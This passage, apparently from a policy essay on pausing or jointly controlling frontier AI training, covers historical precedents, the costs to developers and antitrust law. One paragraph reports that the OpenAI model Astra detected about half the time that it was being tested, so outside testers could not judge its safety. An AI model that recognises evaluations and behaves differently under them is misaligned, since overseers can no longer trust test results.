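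It also helped that each country had other nuclear forces it could use without anyone else's key. Britain had its own bombs and bombers, and the United States had far more. Two developers might likewise accept two keys on one jointly funded cluster much more easily than on every machine they own, but covering only that cluster would leave most of their computing outside the arrangement.

Joint control also depends on how hard the safeguards are to bypass. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in 1960 found that sometimes only a lone American sentry stood between an ally's aircrew and a nuclear weapon. The United States later began fitting electronic locks that needed a code. A cluster scheduler is a similarly weak safeguard if its owner has merely promised not to replace it.

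**Coal and steel.** In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel under a common authority, because the two industries had supplied both countries' armies. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined, and the European Coal and Steel Community began work in 1952. Ownership of the mines and mills did not change. A nine-member High Authority could tax the firms' output, fine them, forbid cartels and require advance notice of large investments. If it found that an investment depended on improper subsidies, it could bar the firm from borrowing to pay for it, but the firm could still use its own money.

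By the strict definition this was permission, since a mill could light its furnaces without anyone else's consent. It is still the closest of the three precedents to the situation of private AI companies, and advance notice of a large investment is much like advance notice of a large training run.

The High Authority could also set production quotas in a "manifest crisis", but only if the member governments agreed. In 1959, with unsold coal piling up, it asked for quotas and the governments refused. In 1980, when the steel industry was in trouble, the governments consented. From then until 1988, the European Commission, which had inherited the High Authority's powers, limited how much steel private firms could make. Some firms resisted, and the German steelmaker Klöckner fought its quotas and fines in the European Court. These limits came nearly three decades after the Community began, and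 their purpose was to protect prices rather than to keep the peace.

France wanted secure supplies of German coal and some assurance against German rearmament. West Germany wanted to escape the wartime Allies' remaining controls on its heavy industry, and it preferred common rules to rules for Germans alone. Belgium received help for its unprofitable mines, and Italy kept its steel tariffs for some years. Many steelmakers disliked the Schuman Plan, but their governments signed it. An AI agreement would need similar concessions, such as guaranteed access to chips or to a jointly trained model, for developers that expected to lose by it.

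Britain, then the largest coal producer in Western Europe, stayed out of the European Coal and Steel Community until 1973. This did little harm to its members, because British coal could not put French mines permanently out of business. A leading developer that stayed outside a scheme for frontier training would be a more serious problem.

### Whether joint control concentrates power or divides it

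The main political objection to joint control is that very few people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Supporters reply that this is already the case. Joint control would at least prevent any single chief executive from deciding alone. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) warns that advanced AI threatens to concentrate power in a handful of corporations, in governments, or in the AI systems themselves, and proposes public and nonprofit development as part of the solution.

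Both sides can be right, because they have different arrangements in mind. One way to compare them is to count how many organisations have to go wrong before someone can train a dangerous model. Today, one is enough. If training requires three of five keys, three have to go wrong, and the developers remain separate, so each can still notice and criticise the others' mistakes. In an exclusive laboratory with a weak council and a strong director, one is again enough, and no competitor of similar strength is left to resist, which would be worse than the present situation. The reply therefore works well for shared keys and poorly for a monopoly like MAGIC, unless the monopoly's own decisions need several independent approvals.

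Outsiders also complain that five keyholders could divide power fairly among themselves and still deny chips to every startup and country without a key. Publishing refusals would help, as would reserving keys for parties that don't build AI. Keys over training also don't divide control of the finished model, which the developer could use as it liked. To fix that, the keyholders would have to approve major uses of the model too, which would involve them in much of the company's business.

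The Coal and Steel Community placed checks on its central body, the High Authority. Firms could challenge its decisions in court, and an assembly could dismiss all its members by a two-thirds vote, but such checks take time. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of other international regimes and finds that centralised bodies can be efficient and politically powerful, but also slow and brittle, and that strict rules make it harder to persuade countries to join.

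Delay is much more dangerous in stopping a run than in starting one. A four-of-five rule handles this fairly well if permissions expire daily, because any two parties can then halt a run within a day by declining to renew, and restarting it requires four to agree.

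## When the capability given up is the firm's own product

A developer that limits its training gives up its next product, along with the revenue, investors and staff that the product would have brought in. Missiles, by contrast, earn no revenue, and the governments that own them hope never to use them. If two rival governments each scrap a hundred missiles, both save money and remain about as secure as before.

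Governments and companies both fear that a rival will gain while they hold back. Even if every rival complies, a company also loses the new business that a better model would have created. Not all the other differences between governments and companies make agreement harder.

| | A state limiting missiles | A developer limiting training | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | None | The next source of income | Harder, mainly if rivals continue |
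| Secrets | Deterrence requires rivals to know the weapons exist | A method loses value once rivals copy it | Inspection is harder, but courts can punish leaks |
| Owners | No shareholders | Directors owe duties to shareholders | Little effect where founders hold the votes |
| Money | Taxes | Customers, investors and lenders | Long delays are harder |
| Staff | Can rarely join the other side | Can join a rival within weeks | Both |
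| Higher authority | None | A government that can compel it | Easier within one country |

### What a year without a new model would cost

Suppose a developer with monthly revenue of $5 billion from its current model and monthly costs of $4.5 billion stops training for a year and uses the chips to serve customers. Those proportions are roughly Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026, when it had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. (An S-1 is the prospectus an American company files before selling shares to the public.)

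If it had kept training, a successor would have launched halfway through the year and brought in another $1 billion a month from new uses. The successor would also have kept existing customers from leaving. Without it, income after t months is

5 × 2^(−t/h)

where h is the number of months it takes for income to halve as customers move to better models elsewhere. Assume for now that the extra chips bring in no new customers.

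| What rivals do | Time for income to halve | Income over the year | Loss compared with training on schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back too | Never | $60 billion | $6 billion |
| Advance slowly | 24 months | $50.7 billion | $15.3 billion |
| Advance at a medium pace | 12 months | $43.3 billion | $22.7 billion |
| Advance quickly | 6 months | $32.5 billion | $33.5 billion |

At the medium pace, nearly three quarters of the loss comes from rivals that keep training. An agreement that bound them would leave the developer $6 billion worse off than if it had trained, but still profitable.

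The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for a company with large business customers. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a benchmark lead shrinks by half in six to twelve months, but that the cost of switching suppliers lasts longer. A bank that has built its software around one model won't switch as soon as a better one appears.

The developer might also earn money from the extra chips. If it had been using half its compute for customers and raised that to 70%, the share AI Futures Project suggests as a legal minimum, it could sell 40% more computing capacity. If customers bought all the extra capacity at the old price, income would start at $7 billion a month and total $60.6 billion over the year, even at the medium pace. That is an upper limit because prices would probably fall, but a company turning customers away for lack of chips could still earn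 more in the first months of a pause than it did before.

The cost of a delay grows faster than its length. With a halving time of 12 months, a developer that delays for about six weeks loses about $0.3 billion to rivals during the delay. If the delay is eight times as long, it loses more than 50 times as much, because customers who leave early stay away for the rest of the delay. These figures exclude losses after the developer resumes, when it may still be behind. The disproportionate cost of long delays helps explain why companies have so far offered delays of weeks.

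### Trade secrets

A deterrent works only if the other side knows about it, so nuclear powers can let inspectors count their missiles as long as the designs stay hidden. A developer gains much less from having its compute counted. Its training methods are most of what it has to sell, and they lose value as soon as a competitor learns them. Anthropic's prospectus warns that insiders could steal its models and that spies could get jobs there under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi cites intellectual property as the reason developers have not given embedded evaluators all the access they promised.

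If an auditor sells a developer's secrets, the developer can sue and the auditor may go to prison, whereas a country whose secrets leak through an inspector can do little more than expel the inspector and complain. Companies already rely on these legal protections when they rent computers from a competitor or show their accounts to a bank. Secrecy is therefore a weaker reason for an American company to refuse an American auditor than for China to refuse one, though it's still a strong reason to limit what inspectors take away.

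### Shareholders and lenders

Directors have more legal freedom to stop racing than executives sometimes suggest when they say they owe it to shareholders to continue. American courts rarely punish directors for giving up short-term profit if they acted honestly and can explain how it serves the company. Anthropic has even more freedom because it is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its investors' interests against a stated public purpose, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains.

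Anthropic's outside shareholders could not easily stop it from slowing down. Zvi describes a single special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, however many shares the company sells. A separate trust elects most of the directors, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. The founders could also speed up against the wishes of every outside investor.

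Money is a better reason than legal duty. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* points out that customers pay Anthropic by use while many of its computing costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash. Estimates of its spending commitments differ, partly because they count different contracts. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* puts the total above $500 billion, and Zvi puts it at roughly $800 billion. A Wall Street Journal report that Zvi quotes counts about $450 billion over seven to ten years for cloud computing alone, and Anthropic cannot cancel most of that spending. Spread evenly, it would be $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with $67 billion for Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

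Anthropic also held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it raised another $81 billion by selling shares in November. In the example, a developer that paused alone for a year at the medium pace would spend $10.7 billion more than it earned, which Anthropic could cover many times over. If the pause lasted three years and the company cut no spending, the shortfall would reach about $86 billion, and lenders might become alarmed well before then. Dependence on outside capital therefore makes a long pause difficult, but it isn't a good reason to refuse a short one.

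Investors can also demand restraint. A lender could make outside inspection a condition of a loan, as insurers make it a condition of covering nuclear plants. No lender is known to have asked a frontier developer for this.

### Staff who can leave

A developer that holds back risks losing the researchers who most want to build the next model. Soviet missile engineers could not resign and take a job in California, but AI researchers can move to a competitor, taking years of experience and probably some ideas that no contract can make them forget. Anthropic's prospectus lists failure to keep key staff among the risks to its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

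Staff can also push the other way. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that frontier laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* credits that warning with bringing fears of extinction to a much wider public. Amodei describes a gentler version of this pressure. When someone chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies that lost out, and says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral witness, but the effect is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of people.

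High pay at AI companies makes it harder to keep overseers independent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will sooner or later apply for a job there, Karpf argues, and somebody hoping to be hired may write a kinder report. An oversight body could require its evaluators to wait a year or two before joining a company they had examined, but it would then have to pay them enough to make up for the restriction.

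### A government above the firm

The biggest advantage of dealing with companies is that a government can force them to keep an agreement. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to a limit and one broke it, a court could fine that company or order it to stop. Nobody could do that to the United States or China. Either can leave a treaty, and the other can respond only with sanctions, a resumed race or war.

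So far, though, Washington has used its power over Anthropic mostly for other purposes. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries, after Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models. The temporary ban on exporting two of its models ended in late June. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that the prospectus also mentions investigations, selective enforcement and visa decisions as possible punishments for the company's public positions.

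A government that can make a developer slow down can also make it speed up, or hand over a model it would rather withhold. An agreement between companies is therefore easier to enforce than a treaty only while their government supports it. If the government sees itself in a race with another great power, restraint depends on an agreement between the two governments, which is as hard to enforce as other arms control treaties.

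### What the companies have given up so far

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was the first time it had stopped any of its AI development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). It paused because of the Hugging Face break-in and evidence that a new model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI's own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow Astra's development at that point.

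OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and continued with smaller ones. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Monitoring continues to add roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. Experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million, which is trivial for a company of this size.

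OpenAI had stopped the large run because of a rule it wrote itself. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the run restarted on 28 August, once the company judged its new security sufficient. By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the "critical" level. It released the model anyway, with extra safeguards and restricted access to the most advanced hacking abilities. 80,000 Hours says outside testers had told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, partly because about half the time it detected that it was being tested.

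Anthropic has held back finished models for longer than it has held back training. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said the company delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. In 2026 it withheld Mythos from February to June. Amodei later wrote, in a post quoted by Tech Trenches, that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". These delays cost revenue. But a developer that withholds a finished model can still use it for its own research, so it gives up less than one that never trains the model.

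Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next pre-training run is a different kind of sacrifice, because it postpones the next model itself. Mynavi News reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. The second group is about 2% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. The company has also postponed the general release of some frontier models until it can detect misuse better, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents all these measures, including the 14-day wait, as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

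Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Some of that rise was unrelated to the delay, because Anthropic was joining a major stock index at that day's close and index funds had to buy its shares. Investors who had read the prospectus also already knew about the delay. The rise is therefore evidence, at most, that a six-week delay didn't alarm investors.

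### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, whatever its competitors did. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that version 3.0 of the policy, from 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but nonbinding. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month.

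In June, a report co-written by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company would pause if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Zvi finds a similar position in Anthropic's IPO prospectus, where the company accepts embedded evaluators whether or not others do, but wants the other pacing measures to apply across the industry. Anthropic also tells investors in the prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*).

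OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a condition that allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival does without them. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so the condition may not survive.

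Under Anthropic's condition, one developer's restraint makes another's more likely, whereas OpenAI's condition does the same for carelessness. Anthropic's is a much better basis for an agreement, but it has no effect until someone can verify that the other developers have stopped, and any one of them can keep it from taking effect by continuing.

A conditional promise is still more believable than an unconditional one that would ruin the company if kept. In the example, pausing with everyone else costs $6 billion, and pausing alone at the medium pace costs almost four times as much. Anthropic's retreat in February brought its promise closer to something the company might do, though the retreat looks bad. The company's six-week delay then went further than its June promise required.

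### DuPont and the ozone layer

Companies have accepted limits on profitable products before. In the 1970s DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. After two chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, DuPont advertised that it was prepared to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. It looked for substitutes, then largely gave up in the early 1980s when new regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes would have cost several times as much, and no customer would pay that while CFCs remained legal.

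In 1986, a year after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, DuPont publicly backed an international limit on CFCs. It said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In early March 1988, three American senators asked DuPont to keep its old promise and stop making CFCs. It refused, saying the science didn't justify such drastic cuts. Later that month a panel of scientists published stronger evidence, and DuPont said it would phase out production. Governments later brought the full ban forward to 1996 for industrial countries.

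DuPont did not act on its promise for 13 years, and it decided for itself whether the evidence was good enough. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise has the same weakness, because Anthropic would also judge the evidence itself.

Substitutes made the Montreal Protocol acceptable to DuPont. A limit on CFCs gave the company a new, more expensive product to sell, and it was ahead of most competitors in that product. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of its revenue. Google, with its advertising business, is closer to DuPont in this respect than Anthropic and OpenAI, which earn nearly all their revenue from their models.

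In AI, the closest thing to a substitute is the model that customers already use. Developers could keep selling it and improve the products built around it, which would cover much of the lost income if everybody stopped together, but the leading developer would not gain anything new to sell. A rule that let developers continue once they had proved their safeguards would be closer to the Montreal arrangement, because the company with the best safeguards could sell a better model first.

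Letting producers steer the solution got an agreement quickly, but many of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to limit those too in 2016.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Nine months later the American companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Every operator joined. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends about two weeks at each plant. INPO grades the plant and gives the chief executive a confidential report. At an annual meeting, the chief executives have learned in front of their peers how their plants compare.

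The operators had a strong reason to care about each other's plants. Another accident could have turned the public against all of them, and since 1975 a federal law has made every reactor owner help pay for a large accident at any reactor. AI developers are in a similar position, although no law yet makes one developer pay for another's accident. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Boston 25 News, says a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's own business.

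INPO's inspections worked partly because others could punish a plant that ignored them. The operators' shared insurer required membership and took the grades into account. At Peach Bottom, also in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that the management was at fault, and the chief executive left.

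Utilities in 1979 also had little to lose by helping each other, because most sold electricity in separate territories at prices set by the state. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would learn things very valuable to OpenAI. Having independent evaluators do the inspections avoids most of that problem.

More importantly, INPO never limited how much electricity anyone could sell. A well-run plant broke down less often and could sell more power, so safety and income mostly rose together. American reactors went from producing under 60% of their possible output in the early 1980s to about 90% two decades later, though better inspection was only one cause. INPO is a good precedent for inspection inside the companies, but a poor one for limits on training, because a developer may have to forgo a profitable run.

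### Sincere or self-serving

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Albergotti (2025), who had spent years judging corporate claims, disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* and thought Anthropic's leaders meant what they said. The quarrel with the Pentagon supports that view, because a company that cared only about sales would probably have given the military what it asked for.

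Karpf also believes that Amodei is sincere, but argues that every proposal in the September essay happens to benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise any that hinder it. If Amodei were worried enough, Karpf writes, Anthropic would have put off selling shares. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay. Wang and Soni report that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Diario TI, says the company lobbies for minimal supervision regardless of the essays.

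Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists readings that range from a marketing ploy before the share sale to a warning that doesn't go nearly far enough. Several can be true at once. DuPont wanted to sell substitutes and the ozone layer still benefited, so a company's motives matter less where a rule is specific and somebody enforces it. They matter more while oversight is voluntary, because outsiders have to guess what the company will do when restraint becomes expensive.

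Public support for limits is weak evidence that a developer is sincere, since self-serving developers would offer it too. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or self-serving. If 90% of sincere developers and 70% of self-serving ones would endorse a slowdown, an endorsement raises the chance of sincerity only from 50% to 56%. If half of sincere developers but only 5% of self-serving ones would make some sacrifice, making it raises the chance from 50% to 91%.

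For example, a developer could let METR publish whether a delayed run and a 14-day wait went as promised. It could publish every bill it drafts for Congress, so that people don't have to rely on leaks to see them. It could also write down the conditions for resuming a paused run and let an outsider decide whether they have been met. OpenAI did not do that in August, and Anthropic has kept the January decision for itself.

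Support for a limit is also more convincing from a company that is behind its competitors. Karpf described Anthropic as the leader in September, while Zvi thinks it had a poor quarter against OpenAI, so it is hard to judge how convincing Anthropic's essay that month was. January should be more informative. If OpenAI and Google have released better models by then and Anthropic's security work is unfinished, Anthropic will have to choose between extending the delay and starting the training run.

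## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to limits

Anthropic can delay its own training run for as long as it likes, but an agreement with OpenAI and Google that all three will delay theirs might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". An agreement among competitors to produce less is a classic violation, because scarcity raises prices. If all the bakers in a town agree to halve their output, each can charge more for a loaf because customers have no other baker to buy from.

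The Justice Department can prosecute a cartel as a crime, and its organisers can go to prison for up to ten years. Customers can sue for three times their losses, and a court can make any one member pay the whole sum. If customers proved that a joint limit on training had cost them $2 billion, a single developer could owe $6 billion.

### Two ways to judge an agreement

Courts read section 1 of the Sherman Act as banning only unreasonable restraints of trade. Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without asking why the companies made them or whether they harmed anyone. These include price fixing, bid rigging and "naked" limits on output, which serve no wider joint project.

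For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. They still lose if a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

Holland & Knight, an American law firm, thinks the choice between the two tests is decisive for agreements to slow AI development. A court that saw such an agreement as a naked limit on output would probably not consider any safety argument, however good.

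### Safety as a defence

The Supreme Court has twice rejected the argument that an agreement between competitors was lawful because it served the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association's ethics code forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen one of them. The association said that competing on price would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether that was true. Congress had decided in the Sherman Act that competition is good for the public, so companies that think their industry is an exception have to persuade Congress.

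In *Superior Court Trial Lawyers* (1990), about a hundred lawyers whom Washington, D.C., paid to defend poor people stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did within two weeks. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that poor defendants got better lawyers as a result of the increase, but it still held the boycott illegal per se. It compared per se rules to speed limits, which apply even to drivers who would have hurt nobody.

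Together, the two cases make an agreement to pause harder to defend. The first rules out the argument that racing is dangerous, and the second makes good motives irrelevant. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different in kind, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not customers. But lawyers would have to advise a company on a pause before any court had accepted that reply.

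Developers might do better to argue that cooperation creates something competition cannot. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), colleges had limited how many football games appeared on television. The Court applied the rule of reason even though this was a limit on output, because a sports league can't exist without some agreement among rivals, but the colleges still lost. Developers could similarly argue that a short pause was necessary for a joint project to fix a dangerous flaw, and that customers would get a more reliable product. This argument seems plausible for a pause of weeks with a specific purpose, but much less so for a general cap on compute.

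### Four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Do rivals agree with each other? | Likely test | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared compute cap | Yes | Per se, unless it serves a wider joint project | A court sees a limit on output |
| Shared safety standards | Usually | Rule of reason | The standard shuts out competitors |
| Each firm admits evaluators separately | No | Section 1 doesn't apply | The evaluator carries information between rivals |
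| Limit set by law | No | Section 1 doesn't apply | Officials encourage a limit but never enact it |

**A shared compute cap** is the legally riskiest of the four for developers. They could point out that compute is an input and a company may build a better model with the same amount. But the government has treated slower innovation as a restraint before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers of conspiring to delay equipment that cut exhaust pollution. The companies settled, so no court ruled on the accusation. A compute cap is meant to protect the public, whereas that delay harmed it, but under *Professional Engineers* a court might not consider the difference.

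The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others building similar models pause too. Felstead considers a voluntary version fairly safe and a formal agreement the riskiest. The scheme is easier to defend if each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who decides when to pause, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product. The notification, verification and penalties that make a pause credible to rivals also prove to a court that an agreement exists.

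Courts usually judge **shared safety standards** under the rule of reason, because common standards often help customers, but they can also keep competitors out. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with 230 recruits, who helped defeat, by 394 votes to 390, a proposal to approve plastic pipe. The Supreme Court refused to exempt this from antitrust law. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* raises the same worry about AI, since a laboratory that helps set a safety threshold influences when a rival's model can pass it. The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would face less legal risk if people without a stake in any developer held most of the votes. A standard for how members test a model would also be easier to defend than one for when they train it.

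**Separate decisions to admit evaluators** involve no agreement among rivals, so a company can invite METR in on its own. The risk comes when one evaluator works for several companies. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the Justice Department has argued that exchanging information can break section 1 without any agreement on prices, and that sharing even combined figures that identify no company can be illegal. An evaluator that told OpenAI how large Anthropic's next run would be could put all three organisations at legal risk. Reporting only whether each company had kept to a legal limit would be safer.

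A limit set by law removes most of the antitrust problem, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. Developers may also lobby for one together. Since *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court has protected joint campaigns for legislation, even when the campaigners want to hurt their competitors. The Washington lawyers lost that protection because they stopped work to pressure the city instead of only petitioning it. On the same reasoning, AI companies may lobby Congress together for a compute cap, but they may not agree among themselves to follow one before Congress enacts it.

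Official encouragement does not by itself make an agreement between competitors lawful. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies said that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that the companies had no immunity, even if officials had tacitly approved the scheme. That should worry any developer that treats the White House Accord, or the White House's advice to settle standards with its rivals, as permission to agree on limits.

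### Routes that are open now

A developer can always slow down alone, and it can watch what its rivals do before deciding. Courts call this conscious parallelism, and the Supreme Court has described it as not in itself unlawful. If Anthropic delays a run and OpenAI sees this and independently delays its own, the two companies have not made an agreement. The step-by-step slowdown described earlier could therefore be lawful.

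Talking about limits increases the legal risk. Anthropic's statement in June that it would pause if others verifiably did so might be a unilateral policy, but a rival's public acceptance could start to look like a deal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, can also act against an offer to collude that nobody accepts. It did so in 2006 over an executive's remarks to investors about ending a price war. OpenAI's old charter promise has a related problem. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that a promise to stop competing is unilateral, but helping the rival would probably require its consent, and the two might then have an illegal agreement.

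The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives partial protection to joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying project under the rule of reason, and if its members have notified the government, successful plaintiffs recover only their actual losses. In the earlier example, damages would fall from $6 billion to $2 billion. Developers could probably use the Act to build shared tests or study how models deceive people. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, and generally those that restrict a member's other research, so it doesn't cover a compute cap. Felstead suggests amending it to allow limits that respond to a specific danger, expire on a set date and are open to review.

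Companies can also ask the Justice Department to state, in a business review letter, whether it would challenge a particular plan. General guidelines on cooperation between competitors would have helped too, but the department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew theirs in December 2024. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 and, according to AI Central, had issued none by July. Letters and guidelines bind only the agencies that write them, so state attorneys general and customers could still sue.

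Only Congress can give full protection. In 2015 it exempted the sharing of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* (Asianet Newsable) reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a similar exemption for AI, covering loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and theft by Chinese companies. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The Banks–Schiff proposal would protect warnings between companies, but not agreements to train less.

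The Defense Production Act might go further. It lets the President sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence and gives those who carry them out a defence against antitrust suits. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. Nobody has tested whether it could cover an agreement to produce less, and a President who opposes slowing AI development would have little reason to use it this way.

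### European law

An American antitrust exemption would not protect developers from EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that limit production, technical development or investment, and a compute cap arguably limits all three. The article can apply to American companies if their agreement affects European customers, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

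The nearest precedent, again from the car industry, is the European Commission's 2021 decision to fine Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. The Commission treated the agreement to limit a technology as illegal even though the companies had not fixed prices.

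European law has a more promising exception than American law. An agreement is lawful if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition. In 1999 the European Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among the makers of nearly all washing machines sold in Europe to stop making the least efficient ones. It counted lower electricity bills and reduced pollution as benefits. A developer could argue that avoiding a catastrophe is a much larger benefit, but it would have to show that the danger was real and that a less restrictive agreement would not prevent it.

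Since 2004 the Commission has not granted individual exemptions of this kind. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, adds that the Commission's only soft safe harbour for standards agreed among competitors covers sustainability. Companies can ask for informal guidance on a new question, but otherwise they have to judge for themselves whether their agreement is lawful and defend it later.

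### The argument over a waiver

In September 2026 Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, replied that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for weeks and needed no waiver (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). Altman likewise said companies should start on safety measures without waiting for an "anti-trust exemption or legislation" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*).

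Lehane and Altman are right about most safety talks and about measures each company takes by itself, but they would be wrong about a joint limit on training. Amodei's word "conversations" also covers less than the second step of the plan, which includes limits on the rate of progress. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much bigger request, for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

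FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, though he was giving a personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that a month earlier he had cited near-weekly model releases as a sign of healthy competition. A slowdown would make those releases less frequent. On 30 September the FTC disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others, but AI Central says it concerns what they disclosed about incidents and how they contained their agents.

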